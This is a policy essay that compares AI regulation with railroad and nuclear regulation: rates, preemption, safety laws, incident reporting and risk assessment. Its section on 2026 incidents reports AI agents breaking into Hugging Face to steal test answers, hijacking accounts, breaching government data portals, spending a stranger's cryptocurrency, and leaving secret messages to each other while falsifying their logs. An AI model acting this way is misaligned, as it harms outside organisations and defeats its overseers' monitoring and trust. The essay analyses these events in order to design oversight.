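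Penn Central, the largest railroad in the country, went bankrupt in 1970, and others followed. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set most rates themselves and sign private contracts with customers, while regulators kept some control where a customer had no real alternative. Adjusted for inflation, average rates fell by more than 40 percent over the next quarter-century. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining work to a smaller body, the Surface Transportation Board. Railroads must still carry freight on reasonable request. They have merged into a handful of large companies, and customers with access to only one of them still complain about prices.

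Historians disagree about whether the railroads captured the commission. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad executives wanted federal regulation from early on because they could not stop their own rate wars and feared hostile state legislatures. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition. He wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

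Albro Martin argued nearly the opposite in *Enterprise Denied* (1971). He wrote that after 1906 the commission sided with shippers and refused rate increases the railroads needed, which starved them of investment. Elizabeth Sanders, in *Roots of Reform* (1999), credits farmers in the South and West with the original push for regulation. The railroads' long fight against the commission in court is also hard to explain if they already controlled it. Capture better describes the trucking rules of the mid-20th century than the commission's first three decades. An agency can apparently start hostile to an industry and end up protecting it.

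AI companies have also begun to ask for federal regulation. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require testing, safety plans and outside evaluation, and would override some state laws on the same subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of enormous harm. Kolko would recognize why a company might prefer one restrained federal regulator to many unpredictable states. But the bill is unlikely to be an attempt to burden smaller rivals, because the framework behind it exempts developers unless they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research.

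### Does frontier AI have railroad economics?

Training a frontier model is a little like laying railroad track, because the company spends heavily before it earns anything and each additional customer then costs comparatively little to serve. Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that machine learning has some characteristics of a natural monopoly, and that a few companies control the technologies on which most AI products depend.

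AI developers nevertheless seem to face much more competition than a town's only railroad. Five leading American companies develop advanced models, and Chinese developers publish the weights of models that trail the leaders by some months. Railroad track lasts for decades, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a company that falls behind gets another chance with the next generation, and the leader has to keep spending to stay ahead. Competition could weaken if a new generation comes to cost more than most of these companies can raise.

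Prices do not suggest a monopoly either. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The newest models cost much more, but customers with modest needs have many sellers to choose from. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler sees signs that models are becoming a commodity and that competition from rivals and open models is reducing profit margins.

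How easily customers can switch depends on what they buy. A software company can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code, although it has to test its product again. An office whose AI assistant comes with its email and document software will find it harder to switch. Wheeler expects AI companies to seek their profits from such bundles, as telephone companies did when they sold calls together with television and broadband.

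Computing is far more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman identify three dominant cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out the computers that other companies use to train and run AI. Synergy Research Group estimates that the three took about three-fifths of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Google also develops models that compete with those of its cloud customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each has a reason to favor some developers over others, as a railroad that owned a coal mine had reason to favor its own coal. Anyone who runs an open model for millions of users still needs the chips and data centers.

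The railroad comparison is therefore much stronger for cloud computing and chips than for the models themselves.

### What utility rules would do

Sitaraman and Pascal would apply the old remedies to this supply chain. They suggest separating chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, so that no company could use its control of one market to dominate the next. Each company would have to serve customers without favoritism, and the government would restrict foreign ownership. Separation could be expensive, since Google might have to give up either its cloud business or its models. Wheeler acknowledges that combining these businesses can improve efficiency and even safety.

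Narechania and Sitaraman want such rules in place before companies abuse their position, because antitrust cases come afterward. They also argue that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate, even though the technology is changing quickly. That argument supports a rule about who may own a cloud company, but not one about what a model can safely do, because that changes with the technology.

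In late 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a government guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure, then softened the suggestion after criticism. In his railroad essay, Wheeler says any public support for AI computing should come with a duty to offer that computing to everyone on fair terms. He recalls that Congress gave the railroads land and cheap loans in return for low rates on the government's own freight, but did nothing at the time for farmers. *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, by the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, also cites railroads and recommends nondiscrimination and rules to make competing systems work together.

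A chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time, so computing capacity is harder to share than Wheeler suggests when he describes it as something people can use without depleting it. Railroads faced this problem with coal cars, and in 1910 the Supreme Court upheld the Interstate Commerce Commission's power to regulate how they divided scarce cars among mines. An agency with similar power over scarce AI chips would have great influence over which companies could compete.

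In his second Brookings essay, Wheeler goes further and says that fair access has to come before safety audits, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This confuses access for customers with access for inspectors. Bank examiners can read a bank's records even though the bank does not have to lend to everyone, and Congress could give AI inspectors similar access without making AI companies common carriers.

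National rules may also fall short. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, a blog post she expanded in May 2026, Bryson argues that big technology companies are utilities that operate across borders, so countries should regulate them through treaties. Governments could join or leave a treaty organization, and its members would share more of the companies' tax revenue and penalize companies that broke the rules. Decisions might need the support of governments representing 70 percent of the population covered, so that no single country had a veto. Her reasoning resembles the argument for a federal railroad law in 1887, when railroads had grown beyond what individual states could regulate. But Congress already existed, whereas Bryson's organization would have to attract members, and the United States, where most of the leading companies are, might not join.

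Some supporters expect too much from the utility model. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in Jacobin, compares the most capable models to electric infrastructure and also calls for a public jobs program for displaced workers. Yet it begins by warning that models may soon help novices create biological threats and can deceive their developers. Fair prices and equal access would reduce neither danger, and cheap access for everyone could make the biological threat worse.

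The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects this approach. Its *Misalignment by design* treats regulated monopoly, exclusive franchises and politically defined universal service as mistakes of the 20th century. It argues that whoever controls the infrastructure can control everything built on it, and that government subsidies are also a form of regulation. Wheeler and the institute agree that public money tends to bring public conditions, but he wants those conditions, while the institute would rather do without the money. The institute prefers to rely on liability, property rights and ordinary law. The history of postal censorship lends some support to its fear of political control, although private owners can also abuse a bottleneck, as the railroads did.

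Economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that if a regulator lets a company earn a fixed percentage on its capital, the company may profit by building more than it needs. Regulating AI prices this way could therefore encourage companies to build unnecessary data centers. The regulator would also have to decide how much of a model's training cost each customer should pay. If that took four years, as the dispute over the Big John did, several generations of models would have come and gone. These problems make a strong case against setting AI prices, but they are less of an objection to equal-access rules for cloud computing, which do not require anyone to calculate the right price.

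### The Mythos problem

Equal access is dangerous when the service can do serious harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

Suppose Anthropic had been under a strict duty to serve all comers, and a criminal group had set up a respectable-looking company and offered to pay the published price for access. Anthropic could not have turned the company away on suspicion alone, or served a hospital's security team first. Its only safe course would have been to withhold the model from everyone, including security teams that needed it for defence.

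Common carriers have historically had some freedom to refuse cargo. In 1866 a leaking crate of nitroglycerin, which few people then knew about, exploded in the Wells Fargo office in San Francisco as workers opened it. In the resulting lawsuit, the Supreme Court said that a carrier with good grounds for suspicion could ask what was in a package and refuse it if the sender wouldn't say. In 1908 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to write rules for carrying explosives.

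Once such rules existed, carriers had less room to refuse. In the 1970s several railroads tried to stop carrying radioactive material as common carriers, but the commission and a federal appeals court held that they had to accept shipments that met federal safety standards. In 2009 the Surface Transportation Board required Union Pacific to quote rates for long-distance shipments of chlorine, a gas that can kill many people if a tank car ruptures.

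Public safety rules largely determine which dangerous cargo a railroad must accept. In April 2026, no equivalent federal rules governed who could use a model like Mythos. If Congress had imposed a common carrier's duty to serve customers on AI companies before writing such rules, Anthropic would have had little legal basis for limiting access to the model. The carrier comparison is also imperfect because chlorine kills people when something goes wrong in transit, while a hacking model can do damage when it works exactly as the customer intends. Laws on who may buy explosives would therefore be a closer guide than common carrier laws.

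Wheeler's version of equal access allows for national security and safety protections, so it would probably have permitted the Mythos restrictions, but it does not settle who decides when those protections apply. Anthropic's choice of who got early access had commercial effects, because a bank with access could repair its systems while a competitor waited. A weaker duty could address this by requiring Anthropic to publish its criteria, treat every organization that met them equally, and give reasons to those it refused.

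According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the Trump administration used export controls two months later, on June 12, to bar foreign nationals from a similar model, Claude Fable 5. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock objects that the government improvised with powers Congress had not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. A utility law would need to specify what happens when a duty to serve conflicts with a security order, and how the company and its customers could appeal.

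### Wabash and the fight over state AI laws

Illinois has again acted before Congress. Like California and New York, it has passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A state rule on how companies build models has effects far beyond the state, like the Illinois rule on freight to New York. A developer usually sells the same model across the country, so if it changes its training to satisfy California, customers in Ohio get the changed model too. Opponents of state regulation have revived the constitutional argument, and House testimony by the policy analyst Adam Thierer cites several 2025 essays on the subject. But the Supreme Court has become more tolerant of such laws. In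 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in tight pens, although nearly all of the state's pork comes from elsewhere. State AI laws are probably safer from the courts than the Illinois railroad law was.

Congress could still override state AI laws, which is called preemption, and technology companies have repeatedly asked it to. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, says that inconsistent laws could drive smaller companies out of some states. He gives the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that it assumes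 would come from faster adoption of AI. Rules on safety reports are also easier to reconcile than rules on age checks, since a company can usually write one report that satisfies the strictest state.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws and threatened some states' broadband funding. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that an executive order could not block states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

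The next attempt to block state AI laws offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock thinks courts would consider a law's effect rather than its label. The draft could therefore have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data.

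The two representatives narrowed the provision when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The new version would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to them. That change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to a release from Representative Lori Trahan. The act's official title, as given in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". Congress used its power over such commerce to regulate railroads in 1887.

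On November 19 Trahan announced a further change, to "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum. If it gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could still demand a report in three days but could not allow 30. Obernolte had not signed on by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, also leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft bill does not.

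The railroad precedent supports a federal floor that states can exceed, at least at first. In 1886 the Supreme Court barred states from regulating interstate railroad rates before any federal regulator existed, and the commission that Congress then created had no secure power to set rates until 1906. If Congress overrode state AI laws now, it could leave a similar gap while a new agency hired people, wrote rules and defended them in court. Even the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" at the panel that Keith covered.

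Bullock makes a good case that states cannot regulate AI on their own, because they lack the federal government's staff and its experience in writing technical rules. That is a reason to build a federal agency soon, but not to suspend state laws before the agency is working. Railroad regulation never became entirely federal during its first half-century. States kept control of journeys within their borders after 1887. In 1914 the Supreme Court let the commission override local rates that harmed interstate trade, but state and federal regulators continued to cooperate into the 1940s. The drawback of a federal floor is that the strictest state can still set the terms for the whole country, which is what the companies wanted Congress to prevent.

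## Do railroad safety rules carry over to AI?

The Interstate Commerce Commission needed almost twenty years to gain real power over freight rates, but it did better with safety. In 1893 Congress gave it clear safety rules to enforce, and deaths from the accidents those rules addressed soon fell. People who compare AI to railroads seldom mention the safety rules, although most AI bills are more about preventing harm than prices.

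### Couplers and brakes

On most American freight trains in 1890, a worker joined two cars by standing between them as they rolled together, guiding an iron link into a slot and dropping in a pin. To slow the train, workers climbed along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one. In 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the Federal Railroad Administration.

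Inventors had already dealt with both dangers. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer brake every car from the locomotive. He patented the first version in 1869, and 7,224 American cars had an automatic version by 1880, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Around 1887 he adapted it to long freight trains. Ely Janney's coupler, from the same period, locked by itself when two cars bumped together. But freight cars moved between railroads, so a company gained little from a new coupler until other companies' cars had compatible ones.

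Railroads mostly opposed safety laws because of the cost, but conflicting state rules led some to support a federal standard, much as AI companies now ask for one. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required air brakes on enough of each train for the engineer to control it, and couplers that worked without anyone going between the cars. It specified what a coupler had to do and left the design to the industry. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. Knowingly working with illegal equipment no longer barred an injured worker from claiming damages. The deadline was January 1898, but the Interstate Commerce Commission extended it to August 1900.

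McDonald gives the number of trainmen and the casualties from coupling and uncoupling cars, which yield these rates:

| Year | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

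The death rate fell by about 60 percent in 15 years and the injury rate by more than three-quarters, but the law was not the only cause. Most of the fall in deaths came before the original deadline. Some railroads were no doubt preparing for it, but an economic slump had also reduced traffic. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* adds that railroads had begun installing the devices after 1888 because they made trains cheaper to run, and that the commission's first accident statistics sped up installation before Congress acted. The law's main effect was probably to make reluctant companies install the devices too, which mattered because the cars had to fit together.

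It also solved only the problem it targeted. By 1901 coupling killed American trainmen at almost the same rate as British ones. But counting all causes, American trainmen still died at more than three times the British rate, partly because American railroads carried more freight and had fewer signals.

Congress went on to regulate ladders, handbrakes and other equipment. Aldrich thinks these later rules did little, because the risks they addressed were small. He gives more weight to a 1908 law that made it easier for railroad workers to sue their employers. A death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000, and big companies began to take an interest in safety. That supports Khan's emphasis on liability. But a hacked company may not know whose AI agent attacked it, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the developer was worth.

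### Reports, inspectors and investigators

Under the Accident Reports Act of 1910, railroads had to report collisions, derailments and other accidents that hurt people or damaged equipment or track. The reports were made under oath and had to state the cause. The Interstate Commerce Commission could also investigate serious accidents itself, compel witnesses to testify and demand documents. Congress barred the use of the reports in lawsuits for damages so that railroads would risk less by reporting honestly.

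Between 1910 and 1913, reported injuries to railroad employees rose by 79 percent, while deaths rose by 10 percent. McDonald attributes part of the rise in reported injuries to the act, because railroads had often failed to record minor ones. A serious reporting law for AI would probably produce a similar jump in reported incidents, which both opponents and supporters could misread as a sudden increase in danger.

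The Boiler Inspection Act of 1911, which addressed locomotive boiler explosions, provided 50 district inspectors for roughly 60,000 locomotives, so the railroads had to do most of the inspections themselves and file sworn reports. Federal inspectors checked this work and could order an unsafe locomotive out of service. McDonald counts 892 boiler accidents and 86 deaths in 1915, compared with 83 accidents and 12 deaths in 1935. These totals are not adjusted for traffic. Railroads ran fewer trains during the Depression, but traffic fell by much less than the roughly 90 percent drop in accidents.

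Passing a separate law for each device left gaps. If an inspector saw a hazard that no statute covered, he could only point it out to the railroad. Congress did not give regulators general authority over railroad safety until 1970, after years of worsening accidents. An AI law that listed particular dangers could go out of date in the same way, and much sooner.

Britain relied more on investigation. The Railway Inspectorate, founded in 1840, consisted of a few officers from the army's Royal Engineers. They inspected each new line before it opened, investigated serious accidents and published their findings, which often blamed a company's management. For decades they could not force a company to act on their advice. They urged railways to keep a safe distance between trains, to link signals mechanically to the switches, and to fit brakes that worked on every carriage. Many companies followed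 this advice, but some resisted.

In June 1889, carriages full of Sunday school children and their families rolled backward down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit another train. About 80 people died. Within three months, Parliament made all three measures compulsory on passenger lines. It could act that fast because the inspectors had spent years working out what a law should require.

### Positive train control

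Automatic systems to stop a train when its driver misses a signal took much longer. Congress asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to study the idea in 1906. In 1922, after years of tests, the commission ordered 49 railroads to install them on some busy lines, but most of the network never got them.

The modern version, positive train control, uses satellite positioning and radio to track a train's location and speed. If the engineer is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast, a computer applies the brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the railroad regulator, began calling for such systems after a 1969 collision in Connecticut.

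On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran through a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. About a month later, a new law required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous cargoes.

Most railroads missed the deadline for installing positive train control. The system had to work when any company's locomotives ran on any other company's track. Railroads also had to find radio frequencies and stop putting up thousands of antennas while the Federal Communications Commission reviewed their effect on historic and tribal sites. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. Speeding trains derailed in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, and near DuPont,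 Washington, in 2017, killing three. The safety board found that positive train control would have prevented both accidents.

The railroads finished equipping about 57,500 miles of route in December 2020, 12 years after Chatsworth and half a century after the safety board took up the idea. Cost was one reason the mandate took so long to arrive. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits.

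An AI company can change its software much faster than railroads can equip tens of thousands of miles of track with positive train control. But everyone involved in positive train control knew exactly what the system had to do, whereas a law that set a deadline for making AI models reliably obedient would require something that nobody yet knows how to build.

### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

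In 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report accidents, so the public learned of them from victims, journalists, outside researchers and the companies' own announcements.

The best documented incident is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, when agents built on them broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

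Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, gives the dates from OpenAI's technical report. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13 and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day, and went public on July 21. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports instead that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face. KQED reports that Hugging Face had already announced a break-in on July 16, without naming the culprit, so on either account it noticed before OpenAI did.

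OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site for weaknesses on May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. There is no evidence that they got into the site that time. He thinks catching them in May could have prevented the July attack, and OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

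In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew but kept quiet until Reuters reported it in September, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It has since set up its own system for publishing cases in which its models act without authorization or otherwise misbehave.

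By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent got around the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something on June 26 with cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and OpenAI found out in September. Australia's government also did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

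Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July and had added a fourth by early September. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the real internet.

OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing cases that embarrassed them. But a company that publishes more of these cases than its competitors looks more dangerous than they do, which is a good reason to require every company to report.

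### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and a person is hurt or dies as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
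- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California gives the developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the statute's text on CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent threat, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Members of the public can report incidents too. California also requires the largest developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York's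 law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

A state emergency official told California legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar view in July, though with less certainty. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could apply, and they could not tell from public information whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In late August, more than two weeks after the official's statement, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Those findings make deception easier to argue, but the category also requires showing a greater risk of catastrophe.

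Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only a report or an investigation could establish. The 1910 railroad law avoided this problem by requiring railroads to report derailments that injured someone or damaged the track, without having to decide whether they showed a greater risk of something worse. The AI equivalent would be a list of plain events, such as a model reaching the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be closed, or entering another organization's computers without permission. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise count events as incidents if they could have caused harm but did not.

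The laws may soon change. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend by mid-November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI, which opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, now wants SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach other organizations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

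### What AI still lacks

Better reports would still not show whether AI was becoming safer. In McDonald's figures, railroad deaths rose by two-thirds between 1883 and 1891, from 473 to 790, but deaths per million train miles rose by only 8 percent because railroads were running many more trains. OpenAI warns that its published cases do not show how often its models misbehave. Nineteen cases would be far more alarming in 1,000 test runs than in 100 million.

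Companies could report how many tasks their agents attempt, or how many hours the agents work, with separate figures for work done with and without internet access. This would be a rougher measure than train miles, because a new model may be able to do far more damage in an hour than the one it replaced. The count of incidents is also less reliable, because AI incidents are easier to miss than train wrecks. OpenAI took months to find some of its cases, and agents that falsify logs can make others harder to find.

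No one has investigative powers over AI companies like those Congress gave the railroad commission over railroads in 1910. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. Mission Local reports that the nonprofits could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular behavior in May. The nonprofits also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, but members of Congress who demanded records got little.

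Those limits ruled out much of what an accident investigator would want to know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a method from aviation that starts with the immediate mistake, then looks at the working conditions, the supervision and the organization. METR and Redwood could say a lot about the agents' behavior but little about OpenAI's management. The British inspectorate shows that an investigating body can start with a few experts and no power to give orders, if it can see the evidence and publish its findings. AI investigators would also need the companies' logs and a law to stop companies from deleting them.

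The coupler requirement is the hardest railroad safety rule to carry over to AI. Congress could require couplers because they already existed, they prevented a particular kind of accident, and an inspector could see whether a car had one. Forlini notes that no known method reliably stops models from taking actions that their developers did not authorize. A law could require companies to keep researching the problem, but inspectors could not check a model for a solution that has not been found.

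A rule requiring developers to contain dangerous models during tests is more promising. In a statement that Forlini quotes, OpenAI said it had blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and had extended its monitoring for misbehavior. Congress could require both measures of every frontier developer, and companies could probably comply within months. Such a rule would address the kind of accident seen at Hugging Face, but not misbehavior by released agents, many of which need internet access to work. It would also be harder to enforce than the coupler law. OpenAI had intended to keep its test models off the internet in July, but they got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about. An inspector could not tell by looking whether a test environment was secure. Skilled people, and probably other AI models, would have to try to break out of it.

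## How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Sanders compares AI to a nuclear reactor when he warns of an AI Chernobyl, while Amodei compares it to the contents of a bomb. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used both comparisons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that he has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he also told the Senate in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a useful precedent. The American commission mostly deals with owners who want their plants to work but may make mistakes, whereas the international agency has to catch governments that may be cheating.

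### How a reactor gets its license

A railroad could put a new locomotive on the track without asking Washington, but nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States without the commission's approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* sets out the original procedure, called Part 50:

1. The company applies for a construction permit and submits a safety analysis. This describes the design and the site, and works through hypothetical accidents and the equipment that would prevent or limit them.
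2. The commission's staff check the plans against its regulations. They consider earthquakes, the surrounding population, emergency plans, the company's technical competence and the effect on the environment.
3. An independent group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the application separately and advises the five commissioners.
4. A board of one lawyer and two technical specialists holds a public hearing, which opponents can ask to join as full parties. The commission can then issue the permit.
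5. The company submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating license. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again, and members of the public can request another hearing.

The commission keeps inspecting the plant for as long as it operates, partly through inspectors stationed there.

Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* reports that 98 percent of operating American plants got their licenses this way. The main complaint, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, is that a company could spend heavily on construction and then fail to get an operating license. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

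In 1989 the commission added a second route, Part 52, which combines the two licenses. The company and the commission agree in advance on the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the company can start the plant once it has passed. The commission can also certify a standard design so that it does not have to revisit the same questions at every site.

The Sanders–Casar bill's two stages of review, before development and before deployment, resemble Part 50. A version of Part 52 for AI would be harder to write. Engineers know what a finished reactor should do before construction begins, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. With every model, an AI company might therefore risk repeating what happened at Shoreham, where a finished plant never entered commercial operation.

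### Adding up the chances of an accident

Early reactor rules relied on engineering judgment, with large safety margins and backups for important equipment. In 1975 a federal study called WASH-1400 tried to calculate how often serious accidents would happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the study a turning point for the method now called probabilistic risk assessment.

Analysts first choose an outcome to avoid, usually damage to the reactor core, and list the events that could lead to it. They then use an event tree to trace what happens after each event, depending on which safety systems work. For each system they draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that would disable it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains.

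Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply and needs at least one of two diesel generators to run for eight hours. Idaho National Laboratory, which analyzes failure data for the commission, counted 136 failed starts in 61,363 attempts by 234 such generators between 2006 and 2020. Its estimates give one generator these chances of being unavailable:

| Fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| Out of service for testing or maintenance | 0.0151 |
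| Fails to start | 0.0022 |
| Starts but fails in the first hour | 0.0033 |
| Fails in the next seven hours | 0.0083 |
| Total | 0.0289 |

Any one of these faults can disable the generator, so the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. Losing both generators requires two failures, so the analyst multiplies 0.0289 by itself and gets about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,200. If the plant loses outside power once every 30 years, it should lose outside power and both generators together about once every 36,000 years. Even this would not necessarily damage the core, because many plants also have batteries and steam-driven pumps.

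But this calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If 1 in 20 breakdowns comes from something that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flood, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.0015, and the interval shrinks to about 20,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the generators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Near Miss at Calvert Cliffs* describes how a reactor in Maryland lost both its emergency generators. One had started normally, but a broken sensor gave its speed as zero, so the protection system shut it down. Other circuits still had power, and the core was unharmed.

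Even with good data, the results depend on what analysts include. In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the industry's calculations too optimistic because they ignored the used fuel stored in pools. It also criticized the commission for setting no minimum standards for such calculations. The commission treats the results as a range and keeps safety margins to cover the uncertainty. It is most confident in estimates of how often a core will be damaged, because engineers understand the protective systems well, and least confident in estimates of the resulting illness and economic loss.

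Nobody can yet draw a comparable tree for a frontier model, because its billions of numbers are not separate parts with known functions and failure rates. Developers also cannot list everything that might start a disaster. Few people would have thought to include agents breaking into another company to steal the answers to a test. Unlike a faulty pump, a capable agent, or a hacker using one, can try one weakness after another, so multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards could badly understate the risk.

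Without such calculations, AI incidents are also harder to rank. The commission uses risk assessment to grade inspectors' findings from green to red, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains. No one can use a similar method to estimate how close the Hugging Face breach came to something much worse.

### What the industry added after Three Mile Island

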